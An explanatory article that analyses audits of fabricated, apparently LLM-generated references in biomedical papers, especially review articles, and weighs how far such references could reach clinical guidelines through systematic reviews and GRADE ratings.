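# Fabricated AI citations in review articles that shape clinical guidelines

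## How clinical guidelines use reviews, and what a fabricated reference is

In May 2026 Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, and four coauthors warned in The Lancet that references to nonexistent studies are becoming more common in biomedical papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the team found these references more often in review articles than in other papers. Review articles summarise a field, and guideline writers rely on them. Topaz said in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* that once false references are in the literature, "they will end up in those guidelines".

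That is a prediction, and it combines claims that need separate evidence. Topaz and his coauthors counted false references in published papers, including reviews. Showing that such references reach guidelines, or that they change any patient's treatment, would take further evidence. In *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, Columbia Nursing's announcement of the work, Topaz says some of the false citations already appear in systematic reviews that inform care, though he does not name the reviews. The consequences depend on how guideline writers use reviews.

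### From a study to a recommendation

A clinical guideline is a set of treatment recommendations that a health body or medical society issues to help professionals decide about care. Its writers usually work from systematic reviews, trials and observational studies, as Nagavci, Schwingshackl and colleagues (2024) describe in *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines*. Some rely on clinical judgement where good evidence is missing.

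The evidence behind a guideline starts with primary studies, in which researchers collect or analyse data on patients. In a randomised controlled trial, they assign patients at random to the treatment or an alternative. In an observational study, they compare groups they did not assign. One study seldom settles a question, so other researchers gather the existing studies into a review. In a narrative review, they choose which studies to discuss and follow no fixed search protocol. In a systematic review, they write the protocol first, then search for every study on the question, discard those that fail the stated criteria and appraise the rest for flaws.

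If the remaining studies measured the same outcome, the reviewers can pool them in a meta-analysis. They extract each study's results (say, how many patients died in each group), calculate the treatment's effect, and average the effects across studies, giving more weight to the more precise results. This produces a single estimate with a 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies. In an example from *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the pooled trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia caught outside hospital give an estimate of 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer.

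A guideline panel then has to decide how far to trust that number. The standard method is GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* defines certainty as certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold, or within a chosen range. There are four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. The people doing the rating can then lower it for any of five reasons:

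- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies;
- inconsistency, where the studies disagree and nobody can explain why;
- indirectness, where the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the panel's question;
- imprecision, where the confidence interval is too wide;
- publication bias, where studies with unwelcome results probably stayed in the drawer.

They can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance when the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

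The pneumonia example shows how imprecision affects a rating. The interval runs from 52 to 6 fewer deaths per 1,000. If the panel takes 10 fewer deaths as the smallest benefit that patients would consider important, the interval extends below that threshold, and the panel lowers its certainty that the benefit is important. With a threshold of 5, the whole interval lies above it and the rating doesn't change. An extra trial in the pool can therefore move the estimate and also narrow the interval enough to prevent a downgrade.

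None of the five reasons covers the possibility that a study never took place. Laura-Maria Peltonen, one of Topaz's coauthors, makes this point in the University of Eastern Finland's announcement of the Lancet study: guidelines and systematic reviews depend on the assumption that the studies they cite are real. (A reviewer who appraises a trial for bias does, of course, need a report of the trial to appraise.)

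The last step is the recommendation, which under GRADE is either strong or conditional, and either for or against the treatment. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) explains that a panel makes a strong recommendation when the good consequences clearly outweigh the bad, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. The panel considers patients' values in that judgement, and may also consider cost and feasibility. In general, only evidence of high or moderate certainty justifies a strong recommendation, so a change in the certainty rating can change the wording doctors read. The World Health Organization (WHO) follows the same order in its guidelines, with a systematic review first, then a GRADE rating, and then a recommendation from a guideline group.

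Topaz was describing this structure when he told Fortune (2026) that with a fictional study at the bottom of the stack, "the whole structure inherits it". That is true of a study whose results are pooled in a meta-analysis. An entry in a reference list doesn't by itself affect a pooled result, because it contains no death counts, group sizes or other data to average.

### Recommendations that rest on consensus

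Many recommendations skip part of this process. Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, examined 76 guidelines that the main European and American heart societies published from 2013 to 2024. About 46% of the recommendations had the lowest evidence grade, level C, which Gomes and colleagues equate with expert opinion. Only 14% had level A, the grade for several randomised trials or a single large one. Equating level C with expert opinion is slightly harsh, because the European definition, which Nagavci and colleagues quote, also includes small studies, retrospective studies and registries. Some of the level C recommendations are therefore based on patient data.

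Guidelines vary just as much in whether they report a search for evidence. Two of the 47 European heart guidelines declared a systematic search, compared with 27 of the 29 American ones. Nagavci and colleagues found that 79% of 66 international infectious disease guidelines reported a literature search and that about half allowed expert opinion as a basis for recommendations.

A German guideline on throat cancer, *Evidence-based guideline diagnosis, treatment, prevention and aftercare of oropharyngeal and hypopharyngeal carcinoma* (Dietz, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), reports with unusual openness that 136 of its recommendations and statements rest on consensus and 43 on a formal appraisal of evidence. Nobody ran a systematic search for the 136, and the experts involved chose the studies cited in the background text. The panel's defence is reasonable. Its resources were limited, so it kept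 the full procedure for questions that were clinically important and potentially controversial, and it says that good evidence exists for many of the others.

A false reference can enter a guideline more easily this way, because an expert who copies a citation from a narrative review into the background text has no protocol requiring them to obtain the paper. But it probably does less damage, since the panel is voting on something its members already agree about, and the recommendation would likely read the same without the citation. Some panels also label such advice as expert consensus. The *European Stroke Organisation (ESO) guideline on visual impairment in stroke* (2025) states that its expert consensus statements should not be regarded as evidence-based recommendations.

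### Two kinds of review under one name

"Review article" covers both narrative and systematic reviews. CIDRAP reports that the rate of fabricated references is 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, but it doesn't give separate rates for the two kinds of review, which the argument about guidelines depends on.

Topaz explained the higher rate to the Chinese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. He said that reviews have longer reference lists, where a false entry is easier to miss, and that researchers use AI most often to summarise a large literature. He added that systematic reviews draw on reviews, and guidelines draw on systematic reviews.

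A false reference in a narrative review is less likely to enter a systematic review than it sounds, because systematic reviewers normally look for the primary studies instead of taking a narrative review's conclusions as data. They may scan an older review's reference list for trials that their database search missed, and could notice an invented trial there, but they would then have to find the trial itself. So a false reference in a narrative review mostly threatens the parts of a guideline where experts pick their own citations.

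A false reference in a systematic review does not affect the pooled estimate if it only supports a remark in the introduction, such as how common a disease is. A false reference among the included studies would be far more serious, because someone would have had to report results for a study that does not exist.

### Three kinds of faulty citation

Discussions of "fake citations" often mix up different faults, which a hypothetical example can help separate. Suppose two surgeons, Marsh and Oduya, published a trial in 2019 on early walking after ankle surgery, and a later review gives a reference for the sentence "Patients who walk early return to work sooner".

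A fabricated reference is an entry whose title matches no existing publication. For example, a review might cite "Marsh and Oduya, Early walking and return to work after ankle fracture, 2023". Marsh and Oduya would be real surgeons who work on this subject, but the paper would not exist.

A reference error is an entry that gives wrong details for a real publication. For example, the review cites the 2019 trial but dates it 2016, or gives it the PubMed record number (PMID) of a paper on hip replacement. This inconveniences readers, but they can still find the trial by its title.

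In an unsupported citation, the entry is correct and the publication is real, but the publication does not back the claim. The review's entry for the 2019 trial is accurate, but the trial measured swelling and recorded nothing about work.

*Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking for each fault by asking whether the work exists, whether its details match the record, and whether it supports the specific claim. Software can do much of the checking of existence and details, but someone who understands the subject has to read the paper to judge whether it supports the claim. Citing papers that don't support the claim is also by far the oldest of the three problems. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) found 46 studies of it, covering 32,000 quotations or references. Well before chatbots,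 *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) estimated that about a quarter of quotations in medical journals contained an error of this sort, and that about 12% contained a major one.

Researchers define "fabricated" differently. Topaz and his coauthors searched for each suspect reference in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They classed it as fabricated if it appeared in none of them, and as a reference error if it appeared under a different identifier. Even this strict test can flag real references, because databases have incomplete coverage of books, websites and unindexed journals. Jung and colleagues advise a manual check after a failed automated search before calling a reference fabricated. Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024) used a looser rule in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*. They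 counted a paper as "hallucinated" if any two of its title, first author and year were wrong. A real trial cited with the wrong first author and year would count as hallucinated under their rule, but Topaz and his coauthors would class it as a reference error at most. Any comparison of percentages from the two kinds of study should note this difference.

### Where false references come from

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that writes text by predicting likely continuations. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) attribute the false information it produces to training that favours probable wording over accuracy. References are easy to imitate because they have a fixed form. Asked for a source on early walking after ankle surgery, a model with no access to a database can combine surnames that often appear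 near that subject, a title made of the field's usual words, a journal that publishes such work and a recent year. The result looks right because each part is likely, but nothing in the process checks whether the paper exists. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reported that the false references in the Lancet study fitted the topic, followed the correct format, credited real researchers and had plausible dates. Jung and colleagues note that systems that search the web or a database may make fewer such errors, but caution that error rates depend on the model, the version and the task.

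Authors can include fabricated references without meaning to. Topaz told CBS News that this typically happens when an author states a fact and asks an AI tool to supply a citation for it. A chatbot he was using to polish a commentary of his own added a false reference. He missed it in his checks, but a journal editor caught it.

Other false references are deliberate. An author can invent a source to support a claim, with or without software. Paper mills sell fake or low-quality papers, or authorship on them, to researchers who need publications, and these papers can also contain invented references. Topaz and his coauthors list paper mills, intentional misconduct and uncritical use of AI as possible origins. Their count cannot show how much each contributes, as Jung and colleagues point out.

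A paper-mill study differs from a fabricated reference because the paper exists, though both can mislead a guideline panel. It has a title, a journal and usually a table of results, so a citation to it passes any check that the source is real, and a reviewer can extract its numbers. Guideline writers have cited such papers. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to one suspected mill. A journal that discovers the fraud can retract the paper, which formally withdraws it from the published literature. When a reference is fabricated, there is no study to retract, so a journal can correct or retract only the paper that cites it.

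## The Lancet audit and its finding on review articles

Topaz said he began the audit because a false reference in his own commentary had survived several rounds of revision. "If it can happen to me, it can happen to anyone," he told CBS News. Other researchers had already asked chatbots for biomedical references and found that 30% to 69% of them were fabricated, according to estimates that Topaz and his coauthors cite and CIDRAP repeats. But Topaz said nobody had measured how many such references get through peer review and into print.

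### How the software checked 97 million references

Topaz and his coauthors took the papers from the Open Access subset of PubMed Central, the US National Institutes of Health's free full-text archive of biomedical papers. Papers in this subset have licences that allow reuse. The audit covered 2,471,758 papers from 1 January 2023 to 18 February 2026, with 125,615,773 references, or about 51 per paper (HealthDay, 2026). The check had four stages.

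1. The software read each paper's reference list from its full-text file and kept the entries that carried a PMID. That left 97.1 million references. The other 23% dropped out here, and nobody checked them.
2. For each remaining entry, the software fetched the bibliographic record that belongs to the identifier, using PubMed and Crossref (a registry of identifiers for scholarly works). It scored how closely the wording of that record matched the wording in the citing paper, and flagged poor matches.
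3. The flagged entries went through a series of filters, one of which was an LLM. The filters removed harmless mismatches, such as a title that the authors had shortened.
4. The software searched for whatever was left in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and sorted it into fabricated references and reference errors by the rule described earlier.

Suppose a review lists the invented paper by Marsh and Oduya, "Early walking and return to work after ankle fracture", with a PMID that belongs to a paper on hip replacement. The software fetches the hip paper and flags the entry because the two titles have almost nothing in common. The LLM filter finds no sign of an abbreviated title. None of the four databases has the ankle paper, so the entry counts as fabricated. Without a PMID, the entry would have been excluded at the first stage.

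A paper that doesn't exist has no PMID, so each fabricated reference in the count must carry the PMID of a different, real paper. In a later paper, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call these references "suspected fabrications" whose titles don't exist and whose identifiers lead to unrelated papers.

Some of those PMIDs may have come from chatbots, which will supply one if asked. A reader commenting under Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argued that few journals ask authors for PMIDs, so software at the publisher or at PubMed Central probably added many of them by looking for the closest match. The comment included no data on how often this happens. If the reader is right, the audit mostly caught false references that were similar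 enough to a real paper for the software to match them, and missed the rest.

### Errors in the count

Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem. If the software had wrongly flagged one in every thousand genuine references, it would have produced about 97,000 false alarms, more than twenty times the number of fabricated references the team eventually reported.

Another audit made the same kind of error. The first version of a study of 50 survey articles about LLMs reported that 17% of their citations were phantoms. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), uses the articles' source files and puts the share at about 0.14%. The earlier figure came from errors in how the software extracted and classified the citations.

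Topaz and his coauthors had independent human reviewers check 500 records to measure the system's error rate. Precision was 91%, meaning that about nine in ten of the references flagged as fabricated really were. At that rate, roughly 3,700 of the 4,046 flagged references would be fabricated and 360 would be mistakes. If the 500 were a random sample of the flagged references, sampling error could move the 91% by two or three points either way.

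Ella Flemyng heads editorial policy and research integrity at Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews. She called the findings "serious" but told Retraction Watch that "we are lacking considerable details about the methods". In her view, confidence in an AI-assisted audit depends on how its makers designed the system, tested it and corrected its errors, and on whether others could repeat the work. The audit appeared as a three-page letter, which leaves little room for these details. Still, the 91% is reassuring for a system that had to pick out about one reference in 24,000.

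The team has no matching figure for recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system caught. Topaz and his coauthors acknowledge this limitation, according to Practical Neurology. Recall is much harder to measure because someone would have to search the references that the software passed for false ones. At a rate of one in 24,000, a reviewer could check 500 of them and very probably find nothing. One way to estimate recall would be to plant a few hundred invented references in the data and count how many the software flags.

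The count of 4,046 fabricated references in these papers is probably too low, even though it includes about 360 mistakes. About 28.5 million references had no PMID. If fabricated references were as common among these as among the rest, they would add about 1,200 to the total. Fabricated references are probably more common among those without PMIDs, since an invented paper is less likely than a real one to be given a PMID. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the audit with one by Zhao and colleagues, which matched titles instead of identifiers and produced a far larger estimate.

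### What rose twelvefold

The 4,046 fabricated references were in 2,810 papers. Nearly all news reports of the audit said the problem had grown twelvefold, and many added that one paper in 277 now contains a fabricated reference. These two figures use different units. The table shows both, with the share of papers also given as a rate per 10,000.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Such papers per 10,000 | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
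|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 21.8 | 51.3 at the end of the year |
| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 | 56.9 |

"Twelvefold" refers to the increase in the last column. Going from 4 to 51.3 is a little under thirteenfold, and going from 4 to 56.9 is about fourteenfold, but these ratios are approximate because the 4 is rounded. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose about tenfold, from 3.5 to 36.1 per 10,000. It rose less because the average number of fabricated references per affected paper also increased, from about 1.1 in 2023 to 1.6 in early 2026.

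The rise from one in 458 to one in 277 was also more gradual than it looks, because one in 458 is an average over all of 2025, when the rate was climbing. By the end of 2025, the rate of fabricated references had already reached 51.3 per 10,000 papers, and it rose only about another tenth in the first seven weeks of 2026. That period is too short to tell whether growth is slowing.

False positives probably don't explain the rise. About 360 of them across 2.47 million papers is roughly 1.5 per 10,000 papers. If they were spread evenly across the three years, they would make up more than a third of the 2023 rate and almost none of the 2026 rate, so removing them would make the increase steeper.

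The rates are still low in absolute terms. Even in early 2026, the software found nothing wrong in 276 papers out of 277.

### The worst papers

Most of the affected papers (2,564, or 91%) had one or two fabricated references. (This 91% is unrelated to the 91% precision.) The other 246 had at least three each, and the totals imply that they account for between 18% and 37% of all the fabricated references.

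The most extreme example is a 2025 paper in an open-access cancer journal. It covers urinary diversion, in which surgeons route urine through a piece of bowel, usually after removing the bladder, and focuses on ways of joining the ureters to that piece. Of the 30 references that the team could check, 18 were fabricated. CIDRAP reports that all 18 fitted this narrow subject, named real urologists as authors and were dated 2023 or 2024. A urologist reading the list would recognise the names and might assume that they had missed recent work by colleagues.

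Eighteen false references are unlikely to be a slip. An author who asked a chatbot for one missing citation and forgot to check it would end up with one or two. Somebody seems to have generated most of the list, and perhaps much of the text, without opening the sources.

The team also found 11 papers from 2025 in a single surgical journal, all with the same two core coauthors. Together the papers had 15 fabricated references, on gene-editing diagnostics, AI-guided nanovaccines and biomarkers from gut bacteria. Topaz and his coauthors consider this pattern consistent with a paper mill, and Topaz told 林 that such batches worry him more than any single bad paper.

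This group of 11 papers is suspicious because they cover fashionable, unrelated subjects under the same two names in a surgical journal. They contain 15 fabricated references, or 1.4 per paper, which is the average for all affected papers, so the number isn't itself suspicious. Two real researchers who write quickly and rely heavily on a chatbot might produce a similar set of papers, so the evidence for a paper mill is suggestive at best.

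The rate of fabricated references also varied by publisher. The team reports on its website about the audit that one publisher's rate was more than fourteen times that of the most selective journals. Topaz wouldn't name the publisher. He told Retraction Watch that the cases are concentrated among large open-access journals and publishers, but that comparing publishers would be misleading without adjusting for how many papers, and what types, each has in PubMed. The sample included only open-access papers, so it can't show whether subscription journals do any better.

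### 16.7 against 10.6

The audit's most important result for clinical guidelines is that the fabrication rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers (16.7 versus 10.6 per 10,000).

The published accounts are unclear about what these numbers count. CIDRAP calls them a "fabrication rate" per 10,000 papers, the same expression it uses for the twelvefold rise, where the unit is references. In the interview with 林, Topaz's words appear in Chinese as a number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, but the totals contradict that reading.

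The rates of 16.7 per 10,000 for reviews and 10.6 for other papers probably count affected papers rather than fabricated references. If these two groups make up the whole sample, the overall rate must be the average of their rates, weighted by the number of papers in each. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,471,758 papers, or 16.4 per 10,000. For the average to be that high, about 95% of the papers would have to be reviews, which is far too high a share for an archive full of primary research. The 2,810 affected papers come to 11.4 per 10,000, which would require about one paper in eight to be a review, a plausible share.

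The figures therefore almost certainly mean that one review in 600 contained at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 940 other papers. That would be roughly 500 affected reviews over the three years. If the 57% gap held in early 2026, when the overall rate was much higher, about one new review in 190 would have contained a fabricated reference. This last figure is an extrapolation, because the gap was calculated for the whole period.

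### Longer reference lists

Topaz offers two explanations for the higher rate in reviews, longer reference lists and heavier use of AI. If the gap comes from longer lists rather than heavier use of AI, a reference in a review is no more likely to be false than a reference anywhere else.

If every reference has the same tiny chance of being fabricated, a paper's chance of containing at least one fabricated reference rises almost in proportion to the length of its list. A list of 60 is then about one and a half times as risky as a list of 40. The average paper in the audit had 39 references that the software could check, and one paper in eight was a review. On this assumption, list length would explain the whole 57% gap if reviews averaged about 58 checkable references and other papers about 37.

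Many reviews have far more than 58 references. If the average were 80, reviews would have over twice as many as other papers, and each reference in a review would be about a third less likely to be false than one elsewhere. This is a simplification, because false references come in clusters, as the urinary-diversion paper shows. But longer reference lists alone could produce a gap of about 57%, and may well produce a larger one.

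Neither CIDRAP nor Topaz in his interviews mentions an adjustment for list length. His first explanation for the gap is list length, which implies that there was no adjustment, because an adjustment would have removed that effect. The team has the data to settle this by comparing the fabricated share of all checked references in reviews with the same share in other papers.

Testing whether AI use explains the gap between reviews and other papers would require comparing them over time. If reviews have more fabricated citations because their authors use chatbots more, the gap should have been small in 2023 and widened after the middle of 2024. If it was already about 57% in 2023, when the overall rate was low and flat, the length of reference lists is the better explanation. The single ratio for the whole period can't distinguish between the two explanations.

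Topaz's objection to comparing publishers also applies here. Reviews may be more common in the journals with the weakest checks. Reviews may also have accounted for a growing share of papers in the later months, when every type of paper had more fabricated references. Either would widen the gap between reviews and other papers, even if reviews were no worse than other papers from the same journal and month.

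The unadjusted figure is more useful to a guideline panel, though, because panel members want to know whether a review contains a false reference, and a longer reference list makes that more likely. The adjustment matters for the claim that people who write reviews are more careless or rely more on AI, but the published figures don't support that claim.

CIDRAP's account doesn't give separate rates for narrative and systematic reviews, so it's unclear how the 500 or so affected reviews split between the two. The rates probably differ, since narrative and systematic reviewers handle sources so differently. Flemyng, who shares the team's worry about reviews, told Retraction Watch that AI makes full systematic reviews of the expected standard even more necessary, and that adding "biased, unsystematic AI slop" to the literature would be a serious step backwards.

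### Why the audit doesn't establish a cause

The steep rise began in mid-2024. Topaz and his coauthors link this to LLMs, which became widely available in late 2022 and 2023. A biomedical paper usually takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so they would expect papers written with AI help to reach PubMed Central from mid-2024.

The dates fit this explanation only loosely. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and 200 days after that was June 2023. Yet according to Columbia Nursing, the rate stayed at about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023. The explanation holds if most researchers started using chatbots to write only towards the end of 2023, or if they spent several months writing their papers before submitting them. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the audit has no data on either.

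Given the usual delay before publication, most papers from January and February 2023 must have been submitted before ChatGPT existed. The system flagged references in those papers too, so a low background rate of invented references, or of false alarms, existed before the chatbots did.

Topaz told 林 that the audit confirmed the problem exists but did not determine its cause, and that paper mills and changes in journals' indexing and peer review had also pushed the rate up. Changes in indexing could raise the count even if authors wrote exactly as before, for example if PubMed Central took in more journals with weak checks or publishers began attaching PMIDs to more of their references. Topaz also said that the causes reinforce one another, because journals don't check references, which lets false ones from both chatbots and paper mills get into print.

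Separating AI from paper mills may not be possible, since mills can use chatbots too. Topaz and colleagues add that an audit of published papers cannot show which models produce false references, or how often they do so. Badalova and Mayr note that neither of the two large audits proves where any individual reference came from.

LLMs are nonetheless the most likely explanation for most of the rise. The rate increased more than tenfold within about two years, just as LLMs, which produce this kind of error, came into general use. The entries also resemble LLM output, with plausible titles attributed to real specialists. A surge in paper mills unrelated to AI would have to be very large to have the same effect.

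### Which false references matter

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity and the ethics of AI at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the audit was "simplistic." In a March 2026 paper, he and David Resnik of the National Institutes of Health had distinguished between fabricated references that a paper's conclusions depend on and those the conclusions don't depend on. Hosseini argued that some references effectively serve as data, and that Topaz's team counted them together with trivial ones.

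This criticism is strong where guidelines are concerned, because the rate of 16.7 per 10,000 includes invented papers cited in support of passing remarks as well as any invented trials in a pooled result. Topaz largely accepts this distinction. He told Retraction Watch that many of the papers with one or two fabricated references are probably "honest mistakes by authors who used AI tools without verifying the output", and that he would treat references incidental to a paper's findings differently from those central to them.

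Hosseini also thinks the audit went after "low-hanging fruit". He sees a bigger problem in AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete but not wholly invented, which nobody can yet detect reliably. The 2015 estimate that about 12% of quotations in medical journals contain a major error supports him. That rate is nearly 3,000 times the one fabricated reference in 24,000 that Topaz's team found, though the two studies didn't count quite the same thing.

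In the interview with 林, Topaz answered that misquoting a real paper differs in kind from citing one that doesn't exist. A reader can look up a misquoted paper and see what it says, but the chain of evidence breaks at an invented one. That is true, but guideline panels can also detect an invented study more easily. They will discover the problem as soon as they try to obtain it, whereas they have to read a misquoted study closely to notice anything wrong.

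A small team could apply Hosseini's distinction to the audit's data by reading the around 500 affected reviews. For each review, they could record whether it is narrative or systematic, which sentence the fabricated reference supports, and whether the authors included the invented study in their pooled results.

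## A second audit that finds many more false references

The day after The Lancet published the letter *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), six other researchers posted a much higher estimate of false references in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues). They checked 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from four archives. Three mainly hold preprints, which authors post before peer review: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science). The fourth is PubMed Central, where Topaz's team also got its papers.

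For August 2025, the new estimate is that 0.27% of the references in PubMed Central papers, or one in 370, point to works that don't exist. The Lancet audit found one in 24,000 over its whole period. (The Lancet's "one in 277" is a share of papers, not of references.)

### Measuring a rise instead of judging each reference

For each reference it checked, the Lancet team's software determined whether the cited work existed. Zhao and colleagues estimate how many references are false in a given month without identifying which ones. Any automated search misses some real works, perhaps because the databases lack a small journal or the author translated a title. The failure rate was low and fairly steady before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If it then climbs while the old causes stay the same, the increase must come from references to works that don't exist.

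The search uses titles, so it can check references that have no PMID. The software compares each cited title with the combined records of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large open catalogues of research. It accepts small differences, such as up to three changed characters, and titles that form the beginning or end of a longer one. An LLM then goes through the unmatched references, removing news articles, government reports and other non-academic sources, and correcting entries where the software had mistaken something else for the title. The software then searches Google Scholar for the remaining references. About 18% of the references in the four archives had no title, and the team excluded them.

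Google Scholar also lists works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented paper can get an entry there as soon as somebody cites it. The team accepted such an entry only if the work had at least three mentions.

The last step is a regression. Each reference scores 1 if the search failed and 0 if it succeeded, and the model is

score = constant + month effect + journal effect + error.

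The journal effect is specific to the journal in which the cited work supposedly appeared. It accounts for searches failing more often for some journals than for others, so a shift towards citing obscure journals doesn't count as a rise in false references. The month effect is zero for November 2022 by definition, and for any later month it is the estimated share of references that are false. Suppose searches failed for 0.08% of references in November 2022 and for 0.35% in August 2025, with the same mix of journals. The estimate for August 2025 would be the difference, 0.27%. Multiplying that share by the number of references in the month gives the estimated number of false ones.

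Several of the team's choices lower the estimate. Any references that people invented before ChatGPT are part of the baseline, so the method subtracts them. In the PubMed Central data, the team also dropped references to journals that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023, because many of the failures there were real papers in other languages. That probably removed some false references too, since a chatbot that invents a paper can also invent the journal.

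The method depends on the older causes of failed matches staying constant, and the team tested this by hand. Eight students searched the web, without LLM tools, for 100 unmatched references per archive from the third quarter of 2025. In all four archives, the share they judged nonexistent agreed with the model's prediction to within sampling error.

### The estimates for 2025

The PubMed Central rate of 0.27% corresponds to about 8,140 false references in August 2025. The team checked a random tenth of the archive's eligible papers from 2020 to 2025 (374,807 papers with 19,245,787 references), so the monthly count must have been scaled up from that sample. Badalova and Mayr list the other archives' rates as 0.21% for bioRxiv, 0.39% for arXiv and 1.91% for SSRN.

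The four archives together had an estimated 146,932 false references in 2025. Part of that total is a forecast, because the team fitted an exponential growth curve to the monthly counts and used it to project the final months of the year. "Nearly 150,000" would be a fairer figure.

The rise began in mid-2024 in all four archives, which is also when the Lancet audit's rate began to climb sharply. The two methods have different weaknesses but give the same date, so the rise is unlikely to be an artifact of either one.

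Most of the increase came from papers in which only a small fraction of the references failed the search, and little came from papers in which a large fraction did. This is consistent with the Lancet audit. A journal that looked only for papers like the one on urinary diversion would therefore miss most of the false references.

Relying on better journals would help guideline writers avoid false references only at the extremes. When the team ranked PubMed Central journals by how often their papers become highly cited, the top tenth had a markedly lower rate of false references and the bottom tenth a markedly higher one. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern.

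Zhao and colleagues have evidence about the cause that the Lancet audit lacked. They ran 127,182 arXiv abstracts through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, and found that papers with stronger signs of AI writing had more false references. Across arXiv's subfields, the correlation between estimated AI use and the rate of false references was 0.44, or 0.36 with a second detection method. These correlations are moderate, arXiv contains little medicine, and detectors of AI text make mistakes, but the results still connect false references to AI use more directly than timing alone does.

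Small teams and solo authors had higher rates of false references than large teams. The false references also tended to list productive, highly cited researchers as authors.

### What happens to false references in peer review

Many bioRxiv preprints later appear in journals, so Zhao and colleagues could check whether peer review removes false references. They started with the 9,245 preprints that had at least one unmatched reference. By December 2025, 3,992 of these had appeared in a journal or conference proceedings, and 2,241 of those were available in PubMed Central with a suitable licence. The team compared the reference lists of the two versions by title. Because some unmatched references are real, they again used the pre-ChatGPT baseline to estimate that 85.3% of the false references remained in the published versions.

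Reviewers and editors therefore seldom remove a false reference from a paper they accept. Even the missing 15% may overstate how many they catch, because authors also cut and replace genuine references during revision. Some false references probably disappeared only because authors deleted the paragraph that cited them.

But journals can also keep false references out by rejecting the whole paper, and the 85.3% doesn't include those rejections. More than half of the 9,245 preprints had not appeared elsewhere by December 2025. Some were still under review, and journals may have rejected others because of their references or for other reasons.

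Rejection seems to keep some fake references out of journals. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a Nature feature by Naddaf and Quill (2026), quotes Alison Johnston, a political economy journal editor who said she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Joe Shockman, who runs Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software to publishers, told Naddaf and Quill that the software flags about ten times as many potentially problematic citations in submissions as in published work. He concludes that publishers catch a large proportion of them. Shockman has a commercial interest, and the published papers may come from different journals than the submissions, but his observation is compatible with the 85.3%, because journals could reject many of the worst manuscripts and still leave the references in accepted papers almost unchanged.

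Moderation at arXiv, which screens submissions without full peer review, shows the same pattern. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected submissions were false, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of false references submitted to arXiv got past the moderators. False references also survive peer review at leading conferences. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counted them there, including only nonexistent works and references with substantially wrong author lists.

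### A thirtyfold gap

The two audits count false references in overlapping sets of papers, so their rates should be comparable in the same unit. The Lancet audit's rate was 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers for the last quarter of 2025.

The second audit's rate is per reference, so I converted it to a rate per 10,000 papers to compare it with the Lancet rate. Its PubMed Central sample has 19,245,787 references in 374,807 papers, or 51.3 per paper. Ten thousand papers would therefore have about 513,000 references, and 0.27% of these is about 1,390. This is about 27 times the Lancet rate, which is coincidentally also 51.3, but per 10,000 papers.

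This calculation assumes that papers from August 2025 had as many references as the average paper since 2020, and that the 0.27% applies to every reference. If it applies only to the roughly 82% with a title, the second audit's figure falls to about 1,130 and the gap to 22 times. About 9% of the references that the Lancet team counted as fabricated were probably false alarms, and removing them raises the gap from 27 times to 30. Adjusting for date would also widen the gap, because the Lancet figure comes from a few months later, when the rate had probably risen further. Roughly 30 times is a reasonable overall estimate.

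The Lancet team checked only references with a PMID, which probably explains most of the gap, because few invented references would have one. If the higher estimate is right, about one in thirty invented references had another paper's PMID.

For every 10,000 papers, the Lancet team excluded about 115,000 references that had no PMID. About 1,340 of those, or a little over 1%, would have to be false to close the gap. Topaz and colleagues describe the excluded references as mostly websites, books and reports, so the false share among those that look like research papers would have to be higher, perhaps 2% or 3%. That is a high rate, but it isn't far from the 1.91% estimated for all references on SSRN.

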